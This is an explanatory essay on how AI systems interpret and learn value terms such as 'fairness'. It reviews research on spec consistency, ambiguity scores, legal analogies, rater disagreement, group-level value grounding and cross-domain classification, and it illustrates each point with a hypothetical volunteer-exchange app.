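Two different models applying the original principles disagreed in 27.8% of cases, and a single model applying them twice disagreed with itself in 19.5%, so most of the inconsistency would remain if everyone used the same model. The choice of model also matters. GPT-5.4-nano, the weakest of the six, agreed with the others only 65% to 67% of the time, while DeepSeek v3.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o agreed with one another about 78% to 80% of the time, close to the 80.5% rate at which the average model agreed with itself.

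Many of these principles were about style, and one was to use "more specific hashtags", so the results give only a rough idea of how consistently models would apply a principle about fairness.

### Stress tests of the Model Spec

An earlier study, *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025), deals with value terms more directly. It used language models to write more than 300,000 requests that each force a choice between two values. In one, a user wants a paragraph with no caveats telling the board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs.

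Twelve models answered the requests. Another model rated each answer from 0 (strongly opposes a value) to 6 (strongly favours it), and the researchers measured disagreement by how widely the ratings varied. They then had three models judge whether answers from five OpenAI models complied with the Model Spec of the time. These are the results by majority vote of the judges:

| | Random requests | Requests on which OpenAI's models disagreed most |
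|---|---|---|
| All five models complied | 76.1% | 17.9% |
| All five failed | 1.1% | 5.1% |

If five models give very different answers and none complies with the document, the problem may be in the document. In such cases, the researchers found principles that contradicted each other or had more than one plausible interpretation. A developer can use disagreement between models to find passages that need revision.

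The judges also had trouble, although all three had the complete Spec. Any two of them agreed about 70% of the time, and kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.42 for all three. They often interpreted a principle differently, so the results could depend heavily on how many judges had to object to an answer for it to fail. For the requests with the highest disagreement, all five models failed 9.7% of the time when two objections were required and 49.4% of the time when one was enough.

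Zhang and colleagues designed these requests to be difficult, so models surely agree more often about everyday ones. OpenAI has also since rewritten the Spec, and the study can't show whether the new wording is clearer.

### Measuring how ambiguous a rule is

Designers would prefer to find an ambiguous principle before they train on it. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, propose measuring how much people disagree when they apply a rule to specific cases. Each person, or rater, says whether the rule permits a case and, separately, whether it prohibits it. The two answers together give a judgement between 0 and 1. If x̄ is the average judgement for a case, then

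disagreement = 4 × x̄ × (1 − x̄)

This is 0 if everyone agrees and 1 if they are evenly split. The rule's ambiguity score, called DELTA, is the average over all cases.

For example, suppose ten uHelp members judge two cases under the rule "Share tasks fairly". In the first case, one volunteer does ten of twelve tasks, and nine members say the rule prohibits this. The average judgement is 0.1, so the disagreement is 4 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.36. In the second case, someone who never offers help keeps getting it, and the members are split five to five, so the disagreement is 1. The ambiguity score is the average of the two disagreements, 0.68. If the rule were "Volunteers should do similar numbers of tasks", members would probably agree more about the first case. But many might be unable to say whether this rule permits or prohibits the second, and that would also count as ambiguity. Scores are only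 comparable between rules judged on the same cases by the same raters.

Collecting human judgements takes time, so the researchers also had a language model play 30 different people. They compared its scores with human scores for 20 university policies on free speech, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.48. This makes the model useful but far from a replacement for human raters, and the comparison covered only one topic.

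Asking a language model directly how ambiguous each policy was worked much worse. The researchers also designed a test to expose this weakness, using some policies that sounded clear but would divide people and others that sounded ambiguous but would not. The model's direct ratings ranked them in almost the reverse of the correct order. A designer who wants to know whether a principle is clear should have a model apply it to cases from several points of view, rather than ask for its opinion of the wording.

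A community that keeps its principle vague so that everyone can support it may not win more support that way. Dong and colleagues found that in four online consultations, more ambiguous proposals were no better at winning support from opposing groups. In a separate experiment on political questions, fewer people strongly agreed with the more ambiguous statements, and hardly any opponents were won over.

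### What courts do about vague words

Courts have to apply words like "reasonable" and "fair" to situations that lawmakers never thought of. Caputo (2026) argues in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* that judges and AI models face the same basic problem, and that AI developers can learn from how the law deals with it.

In his simplified picture of a court, a judge works out what a written rule means from its text and from how earlier judges applied it. Each decision makes the rule's meaning more specific. If past decisions support more than one answer, the judge chooses between them by considering justice, policy or principle, and gives reasons. The new decision becomes a precedent that later judges have to take into account.

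Legal theorists disagree about how judges should use past cases, and Caputo connects two of their theories to methods in AI. Ronald Dworkin argues that judges should look for the principles that best fit and justify past decisions as a whole. This resembles Constitutional AI, in which a model applies general principles to new situations. Cass Sunstein emphasises analogies between cases, and says people can often agree on a case's result without agreeing on a theory that explains it. His approach is closer to AI methods that reason from a collection of decided cases.

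Sunstein's approach would suit uHelp. Suppose members decide it was fair for a man of 85 to ask for help twelve times without offering any, because he couldn't have helped anyone. A few months later, a mother of newborn twins asks eight times and offers nothing. A language model that has only the word "fair" might label her requests fair or unfair. If it also has the earlier decision and its reason, it has grounds to label them fair, because she can't help at the moment either. Someone could reply that, unlike the man, she will be able to help next year. If the members decide that she should return the favours later, the next person in her position will know what to expect, even though nobody has defined fairness.

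GenEth also learned from decided cases, but it compressed them into a formal principle. A language model can use the cases and the reasons for each decision as ordinary text, so a community could start with a dozen cases. But the model can draw a bad analogy, and a confident explanation may make the mistake hard to notice.

Courts have safeguards that Constitutional AI lacks. He and colleagues note that higher courts can correct a judge's interpretation, precedent limits how far later judges can depart from it, and courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague to follow. Lawmakers also leave records of what they meant. He and colleagues adapted two legal practices for AI. One is to rewrite a rule until a panel of language models interprets it more consistently, much as agencies turn a vague law into detailed regulations. The other is to give the models principles for interpreting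 rules, like those courts use. Both made the panel's judgements significantly more consistent on 5,000 scenarios from WildChat.

The rewriting by Clifford and colleagues barely affected whether models agreed about which answer a principle favours. Their procedure mainly selected principles that predicted people's choices, whereas the one by He and colleagues aimed at consistency, which may explain the difference. But aiming at consistency could lead a panel to agree on a precise rule about equal workloads, and the single parents would then consistently get decisions based on the wrong meaning of fairness. A language model also has no authority to settle what a vague word means for everyone else unless the community gives it some, whereas lawmakers and judges have at least some.

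### When the shortcut is good enough

For many tasks, a designer only needs to put a value term in the prompt. If someone wants a model to remove rude remarks from a draft, asking for a "polite" version is clear enough, and they can see at once whether the result is right. This works best when people mostly agree on what the word means, mistakes do little harm, and someone who knows the context checks the output. Relying on the model's understanding of a word is also a good way to draft a definition for people to correct.

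A designer can test it in an afternoon with about twenty cases from the community, including some in which possible meanings come apart. Two or three models should judge every case several times, with the principle in slightly different words. A few members should judge the same cases without seeing the models' answers. Any of these results would be a reason not to rely on the word alone:

- A model changes its verdict when it judges the same case again or when the wording changes slightly.
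- Different models reach different verdicts, or reach the same one for incompatible reasons.
- The verdict changes when the designer replaces "fair" with one of its plausible definitions, and nobody has decided which definition applies.
- The models agree with one another but not with the members.

The last result is the easiest to miss because a designer who tests only models will never see it. Models learn from much of the same text, so they may all associate the word "fairness" with the same meaning, which may not be the community's. Choosing a different model also can't resolve disagreement among the community's members.

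After adding a definition, a few decided cases or more context, the designer can use the same twenty cases to check whether the addition helped. The twenty cases are also worth keeping because a new version of the model may interpret the same principle in the prompt differently.

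## Checking a learned meaning across people, communities and contexts

A few members' judgments can show that a program misunderstands them, but those judgments can't represent everyone its decisions affect. Before relying on a learned meaning of "fair", a designer needs to find out whose meaning it is. A meaning learned in one community may also fail in another, on a different subject or a year later.

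### How much readers disagree

Some of the researchers who compared X feeds with users' values have also measured how much people agree on which values a post expresses. In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025) collected 5,211 posts from Americans' feeds and recruited 1,079 people to rate them. Each person rated 30 posts, scoring from 0 to 6 how strongly each post expressed each of Schwartz's 19 values. One post pointed out that not every disability is visible. All its raters saw a concern for equality and none saw tradition, but they disagreed about humility. Some saw humility because they read the post as a reminder not to judge strangers too quickly.

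Different raters' rankings of the 19 values for the same post had an average correlation of only 0.201. The raters had already completed a training exercise and passed a short test on the values, so unfamiliarity with the definitions probably doesn't explain much of the disagreement.

The correlation does make people look further apart than they are. Most posts express few values, so most scores are 0. If one rater sees only achievement in a post and another sees only caring, the correlation is slightly negative, although they agree that 17 values are absent. If neither sees any value, they agree completely, but there is no correlation to calculate. Epstein and colleagues therefore use these figures only to compare sources of ratings:

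| Source compared with one person's ratings | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o without further training | 0.165 |
| Another person | 0.201 |
| The average of the other raters | 0.260 |
| GPT-4o trained on posts that raters agreed about | 0.294 |
| A model adapted to this person | 0.334 |

The adapted model also uses the person's answers to 25 calibration questions, which the researchers chose because people in a pilot study had disagreed on them.

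A model can agree with people more than they agree with one another because it doesn't share their individual mistakes and quirks. An average of people's answers has the same advantage, and the trained GPT-4o did about as well as the average of eight or more people. Adapting the model to people's earlier answers improved its predictions further, which wouldn't happen if people disagreed only through carelessness.

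Part of the disagreement may come from raters' own priorities. For 8 of the 19 values, including achievement and personal security, how strongly raters held the value helped predict whether they saw it in a post. But two people can mean the same thing by humility and still read a post differently, so the study doesn't isolate differences in meaning.

### Predicting a reading, or predicting a dispute

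Dobrinoiu, Marcu and colleagues (2025), in *Taking a SEAT*, tried to predict individual readings from less direct evidence. Five people labelled 50 explanations from the Súdwest-Fryslân energy survey. They agreed fairly well about the topic of each explanation (a kappa of 0.51) but hardly more than chance about its values (0.014). The labellers chose from 54 general values based on Schwartz's theory, which the researchers then grouped into 20. A list made for energy policy might have produced more agreement, since people found the context-specific Axies lists easier to apply.

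The researchers then showed a language model how one person had labelled the sentiment, emotion, argument and topic of ten explanations, including the one whose value labels it had to predict. This raised the average F1 score for predicting that person's value labels from 0.22 to 0.35. Giving the model only one of the four kinds of label didn't help. With five annotators and scores this low, the method is far from practical use, but the result suggests that a person's other judgements contain some information about how they interpret values.

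A designer may only need to know which cases people will dispute. *Will Annotators Disagree?* (Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of flagging arguments in which annotators see different values, using four annotators' labels for eight values. For example, when an argument claimed that a multi-party system would bring in fresh ideas, one annotator saw universalism in it, while another saw achievement and personal security.

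The first way predicts each annotator's labels and checks whether the predictions differ. It reached F1 scores of 0.25 to 0.36, below the 0.51 for random guessing. The second trains a model directly on whether the annotators disagreed, and its best version reached 0.80. The comparison isn't entirely even, because only the direct models could use extra training examples made by paraphrasing.

The first approach could still report disputes where annotators agree. Suppose a program predicts each of four annotators correctly 90% of the time and makes its errors independently. When all four agree, it predicts all of them correctly only 0.9⁴ ≈ 66% of the time, so it reports a dispute in about a third of these cases.

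Homayounirad and colleagues suggest collecting more judgements about flagged arguments, or having a moderator ask participants what they meant. On uHelp, the flagged cases would be the best ones to ask more members about.

### When disagreement is noise

Asking people the same question again after a few weeks helps separate mistakes from differences in meaning. Suppose uHelp members judge which of two months was fairer, and each answer has a 10% chance of being a mistake. Two answers based on the same meaning, whether from one member or two, then match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82.

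Now suppose half the members care about balanced give and take and half about an even workload, and the two months differ on exactly this. Two random members share a meaning about half the time, so their answers match in about 0.5 × 0.82 + 0.5 × 0.18 = 50% of cases. That is also what pure guessing would produce, but guessers wouldn't repeat their own answers either:

| | Same member, asked twice | Two different members |
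|---|---|---|
| One meaning, occasional slips | 82% | 82% |
| Two meanings, occasional slips | 82% | 50% |
| Pure guessing | 50% | 50% |

The warning sign is a gap between the two columns. If each member answers consistently but members disagree with one another, taking the majority answer will only hide the smaller group's view, however many answers are collected.

Even a stable disagreement may come from missing information or self-interest rather than different meanings. A volunteer may call a month unfair because she doesn't know that a colleague who did nothing was in hospital. Designers should therefore give everyone the same facts before asking again. Another member may call any rule fair if it gives him less work. To check for this, a designer can describe the same case with the roles reversed. If the member's verdict reverses too, it probably reflects his interests more than his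 idea of fairness.

### One shared meaning, several groups

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assume that people can weight values differently but share the same meanings for them. Their program learns one grounding function, which represents those meanings, for the whole society and a set of weights for each group within it. It assigns each person to the group whose weights best predict their choices, then adjusts the shared grounding and the groups' weights, and repeats these steps. It also collects new comparisons from people as it learns.

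The Swiss train survey shows why groups are useful. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, using separate weights for three groups matched 84.5% of passengers' choices on average, compared with 80.7% for a single set of weights. About 262 of the 388 passengers mainly wanted comfort, 88 mainly wanted to save time, and 38 mainly wanted to save money. Business travellers made up 23% of the group that wanted to save time but only 9% of all passengers, although the program had no information about why people were travelling.

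The researchers check the shared meaning with a score called coherence. For each person, they calculate the share of comparisons about a value on which the learned function disagrees with that person. Coherence is 1 minus the average of these shares. It has to be measured separately from the fit to people's choices, because a model trained only on the passengers' choices matched about 96% of them but had a coherence of around 0.5 or lower for every value.

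The full method achieved perfect coherence on the train data, but we can't tell from this whether passengers agreed about comfort, because the comparisons came from the timetable. The simulated firefighters and drivers also shared one meaning by design. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues cite medicine as a field with near-consensus on what values mean, but acknowledge that their assumption of a shared meaning may fail in multicultural societies.

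Coherence can stay high even when the assumption fails. Suppose ten single parents and ten volunteers from the older people's community compare 100 pairs of months, and their two meanings of fairness conflict in only ten pairs. A function that adopts either meaning agrees with everyone on the other 90 pairs and with half the members on these ten. Its coherence is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95, about what the method achieved for the firefighters, who had no disagreement. With 18 single parents and two volunteers, adopting the parents' meaning would give 0.99, even though the function would be wrong about the volunteers in every disputed pair. A designer should therefore look at coherence for each group, and separately for the disputed cases.

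A wrong meaning also distorts the weights. Suppose a volunteer chooses between two ways of assigning tasks:

| | Balanced give and take | Even workload | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Plan B | 0 | 2 | 2 |

To her, fairness means an even workload, and she gives it a weight of 0.9 and speed 0.1. Plan B scores 2.0 and plan A only 0.1, so she chooses B. But if the shared function equates fairness with balanced give and take, B looks less fair and faster. The program can explain her choice only if w, her weight for fairness, satisfies

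2 × (1 − w) > 2w + (1 − w), or w < 1/3

It would therefore put her in a group that cares mostly about speed. To suit her, the app might keep giving tasks to whoever replies fastest, which could easily be the same person each time.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues leave individual groundings to future work. They argue that comparing value systems requires a shared meaning. Learning a separate function for each person would also leave less data for each function. If designers know where the meanings differ, they can list the two kinds of fairness as separate values and keep a common scale. If they don't, they could group people by their answers to "which is fairer?" before estimating any weights.

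### Reading the Room

A program could watch what a community accepts and rejects instead of asking members what they mean. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can do this. They define "normative competence" as the ability to work out from interaction alone which norms a community enforces.

In one experiment, a small model joins two others discussing difficult exam questions. The established members follow a hidden rule, such as writing "brimble" instead of "because". They share their reasoning with the newcomer only if it follows the rule too. Otherwise they reply "No response." Learning the rule helps the newcomer because the others' reasoning improves its answers. The 48 rules are arbitrary so that a model can't have already learned them in training.

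A newcomer with a record of its last ten debates, including correct uses of the rule, still got fewer than 30% of the questions right, well below its accuracy when the others shared their reasoning unconditionally. Even a version powered by Claude Sonnet rarely followed the rule.

The researchers then added a "normative module", a separate component that edits the newcomer's message to fit the community. One version imitates the members' messages. Another writes down its guess at the rule before editing. A third compares accepted messages with rejected ones, and a fourth tracks what each member seems to believe. The modules helped considerably, but the results varied a lot with the type of rule and the model.

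The modules also learned individual habits as if they were rules. In one case, the rule was to include a certain symbol, but some members also habitually added a triangle or the word "velmish". Nobody enforced these habits, yet one module learned to require all of them in every message. Comparing accepted and rejected messages reduced this error but did not eliminate it.

The researchers next limited messages to 200 words and gave members habits that used up many of those words, such as writing a sonnet before answering. Children copy fewer pointless actions when copying has a drawback, but the models kept copying the habits and ran out of room for the rule and the answer. Accuracy and rule-following both fell by more than half for the strongest model used in the modules.

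A program watching uHelp could make a similar mistake. Suppose members always accept one coordinator's schedules, which spread the work evenly and list volunteers in alphabetical order. To find out that members care only about the even split, the program would have to see or propose a schedule that splits the work evenly but lists volunteers in a different order.

Learning a community's idea of fairness may be easier than learning to write "brimble", since people can give reasons for what they consider fair and models already have a good deal of information about the word "fairness". The experiment covers only arbitrary rules and one newcomer at a time, but it does show that a model can reproduce what a community approves of without identifying which part of it led to the approval.

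### The case for normative competence

Gillian Hadfield, a co-author of the paper, argues that AI agents need this ability because nobody can give them a complete set of norms in advance. Communities have a vast number of norms, many unwritten, that differ from group to group. People often enforce them through silence or exclusion, without explaining what someone did wrong. An agent that has learned a fixed set of values would have trouble keeping up, however carefully its developers chose them.

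This is a strong argument for letting programs learn after release, but what a community enforces can differ from what its members consider fair. If uHelp stops volunteers from asking for help because they never get picked, a program that learns from enforcement would treat the block as deserved. Members might consider the rule unfair but put up with it because changing the app is too much trouble.

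Hadfield's account allows for this distinction. She draws on Adam Smith's impartial spectator, an imagined observer who judges whether conduct deserves blame, even if nobody blames it. But a program can't observe what deserves blame the way it can observe a refusal to reply. To learn that, it would need people's reasons, or their verdicts on cases where they believe the community got it wrong.

### Moving to a new subject

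A meaning learned in one context may not carry over to another. In *Cross-Domain Classification of Moral Values*, Liscio, Dondera and colleagues (2022) point out that safety is about seat belts in discussions of driving but about face masks in discussions of COVID-19. They used BERT, an early language model, to measure how much such shifts matter in 35,108 tweets that annotators had labelled with ten moral values. The tweets covered seven topics, including the MeToo movement and Hurricane Sandy.

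| Training data | F1 on the new topic | F1 on the six old topics |
|---|---|---|
| Six old topics | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| New topic only | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Six old topics, then the new one | 0.74 | 0.66 |

These are averages over all seven topics, each used once as the new topic. A classifier trained on the old topics and then on a tenth of the new topic's tweets did about as well as one trained from scratch on nine tenths of them. But training on the new topic made the classifier somewhat worse on the old ones, so a designer who updates a classifier should test it again on the old topics.

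*Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* (2023) notes that all seven topics came from a single Twitter collection. Another platform or kind of text is a harder test. *MoVa* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) assembled 16 datasets that include news, arguments and psychological questionnaires. On new kinds of text, a prompted language model did better than classifiers trained for the task, especially when it assessed all the values at once.

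Adding definitions of the values to the prompt made no significant difference. The model may already have known these standard values well enough, but a designer who adds a community's own definition should check that it changes the verdicts it's meant to change.

A classifier can also score well on a new dataset while missing a difference in meaning. The Twitter collection has a single label for support for fairness. The Reddit collection in *Fairness Metric Design Exploration in Multi-Domain Moral Sentiment Classification using Transformer-Based Models* (2025) has separate labels for equality and proportionality, which is close to the difference between an even workload and balanced give and take. If researchers merge the two Reddit labels to compare the collections, a classifier can score perfectly without distinguishing equality from proportionality.

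A poor score can also have several causes. People may use new words for the same concern, as with seat belts and masks. Their priorities may also change. *Context-Specific Value Inference via Hybrid Intelligence* (Liscio, 2024) gives the example of someone who usually puts freedom before safety but reverses the order in a pandemic. Or the value term may mean something else in the new context. Some apparent errors are minority readings, since at least one annotator agreed with the Twitter classifier in the large majority of cases. A designer can narrow down the cause by asking people in the new context which of two options better satisfies the value.

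### Meanings that change over time

Contexts also change while a system is in use. Wynn and colleagues cite research showing that norms can emerge and shift within a single episode of repeated interaction. In a uHelp group of single parents, the change might take years. While the children are small, members may expect everyone to return help within about a month. Once the children are older, they may think it fair for someone to ask for a lot of help during a difficult year and repay it later. The group still values balanced give and take, but a function that compares requests and offers each month would now give the wrong answer.

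The app's records may not reveal this. If the app blocks members who have asked for more help than they offered that month, its records will contain no cases in which someone went over the limit and the others accepted it. Retraining on these records would confirm the old rule, so the designer has to ask members about cases the app no longer allows.

It also helps to know whether existing members changed their minds or new people joined. If long-standing members give the same verdicts as before but newer members disagree, the group has changed because its membership has. It is up to the group whether the newcomers should adopt the old rule or help write a new one.

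### Five checks for a learned meaning

The designer should first set aside some cases that played no part in training. These checks then cover the main ways in which a learned meaning can fail:

1. Ask members about cases in which features that usually occur together come apart, such as a month with balanced give and take but a very uneven workload. The function fails if it does well on ordinary cases but poorly on these. It's also a bad sign if training it again from a different random starting point changes its answers, because the data then leaves the meaning open.

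2. Put the same cases to a second community that uses the same word. If its members consistently reject the function's verdicts, or give reasons that depend on facts the function doesn't consider, the meaning is a local one. The designer can keep using it in the first community but shouldn't present it as a general definition of fairness.

3. Measure how far people agree, both with themselves and with one another. Compare the function with the majority verdict, then see how well individual members match the majority of the others. The function fails if it does clearly worse than a typical member. A score that is too good is suspicious as well. If members repeat their own verdicts 82% of the time because of random slips, even a perfect function would match only about 90% of individual answers, so a score of 98% suggests that test cases got into the training data.

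4. Give a second model the written definition without the first model's answers, and have both judge the cases several times. If the models disagree with each other much more often than each disagrees with itself, the definition leaves too much to the model. For a formula, a second engineer can write the code from the description alone. Different results would expose errors like the reversed condition in the reciprocity example.

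5. Set a date for repeating the checks, perhaps in six months, and bring it forward if many new members join or complaints increase. Use the same cases again, plus a few recent ones. The meaning needs revising if verdicts have changed by more than members' usual inconsistency. In a group of 20, a drop from 16 members who call a decision fair to 12 could easily be chance, but a drop to 6 almost certainly isn't.
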